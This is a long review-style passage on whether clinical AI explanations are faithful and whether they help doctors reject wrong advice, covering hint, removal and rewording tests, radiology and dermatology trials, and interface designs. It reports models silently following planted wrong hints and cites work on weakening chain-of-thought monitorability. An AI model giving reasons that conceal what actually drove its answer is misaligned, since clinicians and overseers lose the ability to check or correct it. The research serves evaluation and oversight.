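Stated reasoning is medically sound if its facts about the patient are true, its medical claims are right and each step follows from the ones before. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

Suppose the software's explanation for recommending ceftriaxone includes the claim that the patient's low blood pressure makes it unlikely that the infection has reached her bloodstream. A doctor who reads this should spot the error at once, because low blood pressure in a patient with fever suggests the opposite.

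Now suppose that every sentence in the explanation is true and sensible, but a nurse has typed "?ceftriaxone" in the record, and the model would have recommended whichever drug the nurse named. Its paragraphs about *E. coli* and the patient's kidneys could be identical to those of a model that did base its choice on the bacterium and the kidneys. Reading more carefully won't help the doctor tell these models apart. Someone would have to delete the nurse's note, run the software again and see whether the recommendation changed.

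*CURE-Med* (2026) gives a real example of unsound reasoning. A small language model wrote a fluent answer in Spanish that described a mild viral illness as an early lung infection, although the patient had no fever or respiratory distress. A clinician could catch this error by comparing the answer with the case, but not by looking only for the name of a diagnosis.

But a faulty step doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reasoning4Sciences*, cite a medical model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. If that means 68 of every 100 explanations were flawed, at least 63 of them accompanied a correct diagnosis, and a doctor who rejected every answer with flawed reasoning would mostly have rejected correct ones.

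Faithfulness matters because clinicians use a model's reasons to work out what it has taken into account. If the reasons are true and sufficient, ceftriaxone is a good choice however the model arrived at it. But a doctor who reads that the drug needs no dose change for this patient's kidneys will probably assume that the model would adjust the dose if the next patient's kidneys required it. If the reasoning is unfaithful, that assumption may be wrong.

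### How to test faithfulness

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that faithfulness needs an experiment of its own, and that scoring the text isn't enough. Researchers change something and run the model again. Three tests are common:

1. Remove a reason. The researcher asks a question, notes the facts that the model cites, deletes one of them from the question and asks again. If the answer changes, the model probably needed that fact. The researcher then restores it and deletes the next one.
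2. Insert a hint. The researcher asks the question once as it stands and once with a cue added, such as a line naming the wrong option as correct. If the model switches to that option, the cue influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the cue.
3. Reword the question. The researcher changes the phrasing but keeps all the clinical facts. If the answer or the reasons change, the model was responding to something other than those facts.

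Researchers can also alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it.

The removal test can make faithful reasoning look unfaithful. A model might use all three of the ceftriaxone patient's symptoms to diagnose a kidney infection and still make the same diagnosis if any one were missing. The test can also make unfaithful reasoning look faithful, because an unsure model may change its answer by chance when asked again.

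### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They could not see inside the models, so they changed the questions and observed how the models answered.

The hint test added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it.

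| Model | Correct without a hint | Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 74 points | 85% | almost never |

A clinician who read every word of a typical ChatGPT or Gemini explanation would have found medical reasons for the wrong answer and no mention of the hint. In a hospital, the hint could be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. Lopez and colleagues had already shown that models repeat clinicians' wrong ideas, and this experiment suggests the explanation often won't show where the idea came from. Claude was open about the hint, which would have helped a reader, but it still followed the hint.

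The experiment probably overstates how easily a casual remark in a record would sway these models, since the hint explicitly named one answer as correct. Afolabi and colleagues also used software that searched for particular phrases, so it may have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint. A reader might still have rejected many of these answers on medical grounds, because an explanation that defends a wrong diagnosis has to misuse or leave out some of the evidence, and a doctor who knows the subject may notice.

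Another cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time. Earlier research had found models more susceptible to this cue. Newer models may be more resistant, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal the effect.

For the removal test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one step's evidence at a time, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. They call this a lower bound because removing one step at a time misses steps that matter in combination.

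They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which they treat as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. ChatGPT had only about eight wrong answers to correct, and its overall accuracy fell by two points when steps were missing. For the other two models, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

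The researchers also asked five physicians to rate the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings. Their good opinion of the answers doesn't conflict with the hint results, because they were judging whether the answers were sound, meaning accurate, consistent, complete and safe.

### Cited facts that don't change the answer

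Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a larger removal test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. Six models, most of them small or openly available, answered 150 MedQA questions and cited five clinical concepts for each answer. The researchers removed the concepts one at a time. On average, 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

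One question concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and therefore predicted low parathyroid hormone. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial features. They concluded that the answer depended on the heart defect and that the model had cited the facial features without using them. However, they also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as necessary, and neither term appears in the printed case description, so it's unclear what they removed.

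Surprisingly, removals changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. The difference could also come from the limits of the removal test. Easy questions may contain several clues that each point to the right answer, so no single clue is necessary. Models are also likely to be less confident in their wrong answers, which would then change more often by chance.

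Chance could explain much of the result for some models. OpenBioLLM-8B gave its most common answer in only 73% of repeated runs. If the removal test used the same settings, about a quarter of its answers would have changed even with nothing removed, which is close to the 28% of its concepts that counted as necessary. MedGemma-27B gave its most common answer 96% of the time, so chance explains much less of the 23% of its concepts that counted as necessary. Because redundant clues lower the measured share and chance raises it, 23.3% is a poor estimate of how many stated reasons are real.

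The rewording test has a similar weakness. MedGemma's answers stayed the same after rewording 90% of the time, and OpenBioLLM's 49% of the time. But in the newborn's case, the rewording that changed GPT-4o-mini's diagnosis replaced the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features". This removed clinical detail, so a doctor might have changed the diagnosis too.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against using a second model as a check. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited overlapped. The low overlap may be due more to the measure than to the models, since a single model's concepts overlapped by only 3–14% when it answered the same question again. The measure may count different wordings of one idea as different concepts. Still, a doctor can't assume that two models that agree on ceftriaxone chose it for the same reasons.

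### Can careful readers guess which steps mattered?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 people who had university degrees but were not recruited as clinicians. They read models' step-by-step reasoning about school maths problems. For each of 50 questions, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if the researchers removed it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, nor did those with a technical background or experience with AI.

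One problem asked how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally pick the one that gives the distance. The model wrote the same thing without the sentence giving the distance, presumably because the distance was also in the question.

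This is a hard test because it concerns what shaped one sentence, while a clinician cares about what determined the recommendation. Clinicians might also do better with medical text, where their knowledge would help. But these participants had short, simple texts, plenty of time and a bonus for doing well, and they still did barely better than guessing.

As models improve, their written reasoning may also become less complete. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

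### When good diagnoses come with good reasoning

The best evidence on the other side comes from a study of real patients' records. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the records of 300 patients from a large public hospital in South Africa. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. A jury of three language models scored the ten models' diagnoses and the reasoning behind them from 1 to 5.

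The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they ranked the outputs identically. Bassett and colleagues report 3,033 case-model combinations, although ten models and 300 cases can give at most 3,000. The scores never differed by three points or more, which Bassett and colleagues argue rules out superficial pattern-matching.

The reasoning scores closely followed the diagnosis scores, so the models probably weren't just attaching generic medical prose to their diagnoses. But the scores would match both for a model that explained its reasoning faithfully and for one that picked a diagnosis by a shortcut and then wrote a case for it. The second model's justification would resemble an expert's when the shortcut led to the right diagnosis, and would argue for the wrong disease when it didn't.

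The scoring method may also have linked the two numbers. The same jury gave both, and it knew the reference diagnosis but never saw the patient's case. Jurors who know a diagnosis is wrong will probably mark down the reasoning for it, and without the case they can't check whether that reasoning misstates a blood test. The doctor on the ward, by contrast, has the patient's record but no reference diagnosis.

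An accident in the study comes closer to testing what influenced the models. The researchers first supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read. When they reran the cases with readable reports, six of the seven models they compared scored higher, by 0.09 to 0.37 points. The seventh, Claude 4.1 Opus, did not improve. So most of the models were using the reports. To test faithfulness, the researchers would also have had to check whether diagnoses changed in the cases where the model's reasoning cited the report.

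### What full reading can catch

For the doctor with the septic patient, what matters is which mistakes are visible in the text and which are visible only somewhere else.

| Problem with the ceftriaxone explanation | Would full reading catch it? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Usually, if the doctor knows the subject | The case itself, or a guideline |
| The stated dose is wrong | Only if the doctor knows the right one | A drug reference |
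| The patient is allergic to the drug and the text doesn't mention it | Only if the doctor knows of the allergy or thinks to ask | The allergy list, or the patient |
| The text wrongly rules out resistant bacteria | Only if the doctor already knows about the old culture | Laboratory results from all clinics |
| The stated reasons didn't produce the advice | Almost never | Repeated runs with the facts changed |

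Reading the full explanation works best for the first row, which may partly explain why step-by-step explanations have helped radiologists. Reading it all can also remind a doctor to look something up. Ferdinan and colleagues describe experts who use a model's reasoning to check that it hasn't skipped an essential step, such as looking for contraindications. But noticing that the explanation doesn't mention allergies only helps if the doctor then checks the allergy list.

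A doctor who has found the old culture could do a small faithfulness test by adding the laboratory report to the record and asking the software again. If it still recommended ceftriaxone, its sentence about resistance evidently had little effect on the recommendation. A switch to another drug would be less informative, because models also tend to change their answers to agree with clinicians. Either way, the doctor would already know from the culture that this patient needs a different antibiotic. The test is more useful to a hospital or developer, who can run it on hundreds of old cases before anyone relies on the software.

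## Which kinds of explanation help clinicians reject wrong advice?

So far, no kind of explanation has reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy in one fairly large experiment, but the radiologists who saw it accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got a plain answer. In other experiments, written reasons made lay people and non-specialist doctors rely more on wrong advice.

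### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They asked 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 patients each. Every case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

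- no AI
- a plain answer, which named one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diseases from most to least likely, with a short reason for each
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

GPT-4 wrote all the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in, so the errors were real ones.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who saw a plain answer were 5.0 points more accurate than those without AI, and those who saw a differential diagnosis 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the plain-answer group and 9.7 points more accurate than the differential-diagnosis group.

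Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation itself was correct.

| Format | Cases where the AI was right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
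| Differential diagnosis (first disease listed) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a differential diagnosis. But they accepted about as many with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer, which was a third as long. The clearest advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain answer was that radiologists followed correct advice more often, which is valuable but different from catching errors.

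The differential diagnosis did badly, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diseases to avoid settling on one too early. One of the cases suggests how such a list can mislead. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and gave reasons why four other diseases fitted less well. It left out melanoma, so a radiologist could have agreed with every comparison and still missed the disease.

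Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first disease on the list was wrong, the right one came second.

### How much credit does the reasoning deserve?

The step-by-step group also had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. When it gave a differential diagnosis, the first disease on the list was right in 13. Each additional right answer can raise a radiologist's score over 20 cases by up to five points. Better advice could therefore account for up to five points of the 7.2-point lead over the plain answer and all of the 9.7-point lead over the differential diagnosis.

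Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer. They then looked only at cases where the AI had been right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were right in 78% of these cases without AI, 90% with a plain answer, 96% with a differential diagnosis and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit in this subset.

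The researchers point out that this second comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also has little to do with wrong advice. The percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and the radiologists got so many of them right that the AI was probably right in nearly all.

The experiment included little wrong advice. In the step-by-step group, 23 radiologists each saw four wrong diagnoses, and they gave the AI's answer in 28 of those 92 decisions. The AI was also wrong on partly different cases in each format, so one format's errors may have been easier to spot.

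The results also leave out 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part, mostly because they didn't finish. If having 189 words to read for each case made more of the less patient radiologists give up, those who remained in that group may have been unusually careful. The researchers report that the lead over the plain answer was no longer significant at the 5% level after they adjusted for experience and similar characteristics.

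The experiment also did not measure whether the radiologists read the explanations. At the reading speeds of medical students in the eye-tracking study by Soltan and colleagues, a step-by-step answer would take about 56 seconds to read carefully and 24 seconds to skim. Some radiologists may have read every step, while others may have taken the length of the text as a sign that the answer was sound. Both groups would follow right advice more often, but they would treat wrong advice differently, and the data on wrong advice are the most limited.

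GPT-4 is also well behind current models. On its own it was more accurate than each group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better on average by copying its answers. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to see in its reasoning.

### Written reasons for lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared written reasons with other formats in two experiments on skin disease, in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (final version published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In the first, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, in which they could name up to three diseases for each photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the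 time.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Some people saw nothing else, and the rest also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis or a short list of written reasons. The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images. The researchers told it the predicted diagnosis and asked it to explain why, so it gave reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones. GPT-4V had not made the diagnosis, so its reasons could match the actual basis for the prediction only by chance.

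The table shows how much accuracy changed with AI advice, in percentage points.

| What people saw with the prediction | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

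For lay people, written reasons made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful. Neither difference from the bare prediction was significant by itself, but the two together were. In one case, the AI called a harmless but unusual-looking mole a melanoma, and the written explanation was that its two halves didn't match. This was a plausible reading of an ambiguous picture, and lay people had no good way to dispute it.

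Written reasons still gave lay people the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. By these figures, written reasons lead to better accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who measured only average accuracy would choose the format that reduced accuracy most when the AI was wrong.

News accounts differ on how written explanations affected physicians. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports the same advantage but adds that it wasn't statistically significant.

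The preprint's tables support the more cautious account. Physicians' first diagnoses improved by 8.1 points less with written reasons than with the bare prediction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. When any of a physician's three diagnoses counted, the heat map did slightly better than the bare prediction. So the experiment doesn't show that written reasons make physicians worse, or that physicians are better off without explanations.

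The evidence on wrong advice is even less conclusive. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw written reasons did 2.8 points better than those who saw only the prediction, with a confidence interval from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. The written reasons could have had a useful benefit, done real harm or made no difference.

### Were the physicians really resilient?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, so Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls clinical expertise a "firewall". But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without losing accuracy.

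The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This measure has a similar problem. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the AI had got wrong, and could easily count as deferential. So differences in how much dermatology people knew may partly explain why more students were deferential and why deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice.

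Still, physicians may resist bad explanations better than lay people do. Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits how the clinicians in the think-aloud study by Rahdari and colleagues used a chatbot, though many were looking for reassurance. But having a diagnosis in mind does little to protect a doctor when that diagnosis is wrong.

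Written reasons did have one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). However, this correlation seems to compare physicians with each other. If so, it means that more accurate physicians were also more confident, but not necessarily that a physician became less sure when the AI was wrong. Only that drop in confidence would help a doctor decide whether to open the laboratory results.

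### Heat maps, boxes and matching images

A visual explanation might seem easier to check than a written one, because the clinician can compare it directly with the scan. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model is systematically wrong. They gave 457 hospital clinicians short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

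Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one, but the difference between the two drops wasn't significant. The heat maps should have helped, because they showed that the biased models relied on parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease. Many clinicians may not have known that this was a warning sign.

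Boxes around suspicious areas can make clinicians quicker to agree with AI advice. In an experiment with 220 physicians, most of them radiologists in training, some saw boxes on the chest X-ray and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside it. When the advice was right, physicians were right 93% of the time with boxes and 85% with the example image. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 24% and 26%. Physicians spent less time on advice with boxes, and they agreed with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation.

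In Nicolson and colleagues' fetal-age experiment, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated ages from 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had matched, but this improvement wasn't significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

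Participants responded very differently to the explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images without explanations to 98% with them, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would improve. Explanations had similarly mixed effects on the dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues. A hospital that turns on explanations for everyone may therefore help some staff and hinder others.

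Nicolson and colleagues also measured what they call appropriate reliance, which is how often participants relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, and didn't when it was further away. It rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, which could easily be chance. With ten people, the study could have missed a worthwhile effect, particularly because the statistical test treated the same ten people at two stages as separate groups. Participants always saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

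### Good reasons for a wrong answer

Most of these experiments test whether an explanation helps, without assessing its quality. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) varied both the presence and the quality of explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right about 70% of the time.

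The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they had a radiologist's tone and hedges. They led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format. This may be because the map gives clinicians a location to check the text against. For example, a sentence about a shadow at the base of the left lung is easier to doubt when the map highlights a different area.

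Three radiologists had scored how accurate each explanation was. An explanation can be largely accurate even when the advice is wrong. For example, it might correctly describe a shadow in the lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is an infection. Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations of right or wrong advice and accurate or inaccurate explanation as follows.

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
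|---|---|---|
| Explanation is mostly inaccurate | Revealing: the poor explanation helps the reader spot the error | Confusing: the reader may reject good advice |
| Explanation is mostly accurate | Misleading: the reader is more likely to accept the error | Convincing: the reader accepts good advice |

On this account, an explanation protects against wrong advice only if it gets worse when the advice does. A developer who makes the explanations more accurate without improving the advice would move errors from the "revealing" box to the "misleading" one. The explanation for ceftriaxone is close to misleading because most of it is true.

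The results from Spitzer and colleagues don't fit this pattern. Their radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis from the differential list 80% of the time when the explanation had errors and 63% of the time when it didn't. With plain answers, the rates were 31% and 25%. If errors in the explanation helped radiologists notice wrong advice, they would have accepted it less often when the explanation had errors. But each percentage comes from only a few cases, and some of the wrong diagnoses may have been tempting for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

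Kayser and colleagues also asked participants after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been, and offered double pay to the top fifth of performers. Both measures would encourage participants to read the explanations, so it is hard to attribute the over-reliance they found to skimming alone. A written explanation can make people more convinced of a wrong answer even when they have good reason to read it.

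### Why the results differ

The table compares how each format performed when the advice was wrong, along with what the reader could check on the screen.

| Study and readers | Comparison | Result when the advice was wrong | What the reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning and plain answer | Accepted about equally often (30% and 25–31%) | Each step, against the scan and a short description |
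| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written reasons and bare prediction | Larger fall in accuracy (21 points and 15 points) | Vague visual features, without training |
| Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians | Written reasons and bare prediction | No significant difference | Visual features of diseases they rarely recognised |
| Kayser and colleagues, non-specialist doctors and students | Written explanation and advice alone | More over-reliance, reduced by a heat map | Findings on an X-ray, with some training |
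| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | Heat map and advice alone | No significant difference (9 and 11 points lost) | Whether the marked area was relevant |

Expertise probably explains part of the pattern. The radiologists were working in their own field and could compare each step with a scan they knew how to read, while the lay people had only a short tutorial on melanoma. The doctors and students in *Fool Me Once?* had enough training to follow a radiologist's sentence but perhaps not enough to dispute it. Expertise can't explain the whole pattern, though. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so the radiologists who rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning would presumably have accepted most wrong diagnoses shown at the top of a list.

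The formats also call for different kinds of judgment. A chain of reasoning that ends in one diagnosis encourages readers to check whether the diagnosis follows, while a ranked list encourages them to choose from the list. A box on an X-ray draws their attention to one area, which is efficient if that area is the right one. These differences give us reason to expect different errors from different formats, but the experiments haven't isolated the effect of format because the amount of text and the accuracy of the advice also changed.

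How an explanation was produced also matters. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were, at least nominally, part of how it reached a diagnosis, and every wrong diagnosis in that group came with a faulty explanation. In the dermatology experiments, a second model defended an answer it had not produced, under instructions to be brief and list only signs it was certain of. Those instructions left no room for the doubts or contrary evidence that readers could have used to find weaknesses in the answer.

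Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in sample size. If clinicians would accept 30% of wrong advice with one format and 20% with another, an experiment needs about 290 decisions about wrong advice for each format to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person makes several of them. The 85 people in the study by Kayser and colleagues made roughly 510 for each format. The step-by-step group in the radiology experiment made 92, and the primary care physicians made about 95 for each format. The radiology and primary care experiments were too small to reliably detect a ten-point improvement, so their null results are weak evidence that the format makes no difference.

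The experiments also favour explanations because, as in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the evidence needed to judge the advice was on the screen. The same formats would help the septic woman's doctor less. Step-by-step reasoning would repeat the false statement about resistant bacteria. A list of alternative antibiotics might include a drug that works, but would rank it lower because of the same false statement. A heat map would have nothing to mark. The software could best expose the error by showing the doctor the old culture report.

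## Which interface changes make clinicians check more?

A few interface changes have led clinicians to look more closely at the evidence, or to reason better, when AI advice is wrong. The gains are modest, and it's rarely clear whether clinicians caught more errors. Designers have tried to make checking easier, to make clinicians think before they accept advice, and to show doubt about the advice that most needs checking. The most encouraging trial so far used a traffic light to rate a chatbot's answers.

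### A card that says where to look

If clinicians check when the benefit seems worth the effort, an interface that makes checking easier should lead them to check more. Han, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 people with clinical training, 26 of them medical students, whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, six of which were wrong, and didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was.

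Half the participants also had a "View evidence" button. Clicking it opened a card that listed an area of the X-ray to inspect and signs to look for, such as a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. The card contained no diagnosis, confidence score or heat map, so it showed participants how to check the advice without giving them a second opinion. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often participants' gaze moved between the AI's recommendation and the X-ray.

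The table shows results for cases where the advice was wrong. A "check" means the participant zoomed in, inspected part of the X-ray or opened the card.

| With wrong advice | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze transitions between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
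| Accepted it after a check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected it without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| Rejected it after a check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected it in total | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The differences in gaze were statistically significant. In the researchers' statistical model, the card increased the time spent looking at the X-ray by about 24% when the advice was wrong and 13% when it was right. A good checking aid should work this way, adding the most effort where it's needed. However, every participant saw the same advice for a given X-ray, so the six with wrong advice may just have been images worth a second look. Participants with the card also took longer overall, and they spent the same share of their time on the X-ray as those without it.

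The effect on decisions is much less certain. The rise in correct rejections was about nine more decisions out of 168. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 percentage points worse to 16 points better. Han and colleagues don't treat the difference as evidence of better diagnosis, and the drop in unchecked acceptance of wrong advice wasn't significant either. Neither group did well, since tossing a coin would have rejected half of the wrong recommendations. However, the correct answers came from the labels in a public dataset, some of which may be wrong.

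Participants who had the card made no recorded check in 62.5% of the cases with wrong advice, so they left the card closed in at least that many. The card may have had a large effect when people did open it, or the button alone may have reminded them to look again. The group with the card also happened to include more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it), and less experienced readers may look back and forth more anyway.

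The researchers also told half of the participants that a mistake could delay a patient's follow-up or treatment. The warning had no significant effect on where people looked, although the cost-benefit account predicts more checking when more is at stake. Reading about a risk to an imaginary patient may not have made the stakes feel higher.

A similar card for the ceftriaxone recommendation could show the prompt "check earlier urine cultures from all clinics" and link to the results. A designer could write the prompt once and attach it to every antibiotic recommendation for a urinary infection. It would appear even when the model's reasoning wrongly ruled out resistant bacteria, and the link would shorten the search that makes this check slow.

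### Displays clinicians like

Rahdari and colleagues asked clinicians what they would want to see instead of paragraphs of text, and walked them through 14 designs for displaying treatment recommendations. The most popular was a dashboard that gave each antibiotic a score, with colour-coded reasons. Participants also liked side-by-side cards and a graph that showed which drugs the system had ruled out and at which checkpoint, such as kidney safety. They reacted negatively to a slider and a light bulb.

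Participants valued having everything in view at once. They were much less keen on designs that required zooming or opening layers, and one said, "If I have to zoom in and out, I'm already annoyed." This preference seems to count against the evidence card, which people had to click to open, and may help explain why they so often left it closed.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The clinicians complained that clicking made them lose sight of the options they were comparing, whereas the evidence card opened in its own space without moving the X-ray. A hospital could also display the card's advice permanently. That would save a click, but people may stop noticing a permanent message, and deciding to open the card may be part of what makes them look. An experiment could settle this by comparing a permanent card with one that people must open.

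The clinicians reacted to designs on a screen and never used them to treat a case. Their preferences help predict which tools they would tolerate, but don't show which displays would help them notice a wrong recommendation. For example, the graph could show the false statement "no resistant bacteria" as a checkpoint that ceftriaxone had passed. The statement would be easier to find there than in the fourth paragraph, but it would look just as true.

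### Faster review, same errors

A study outside medicine shows that a better review interface can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied employees of a large technology company as they checked the work of an AI agent that browses the web to answer questions. Like a clinician with a long explanation, each employee had a record of many steps, one of which might be wrong.

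The researchers first compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between formats. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that process especially prominent. The graph that clinicians liked also emphasises the path to a recommendation, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

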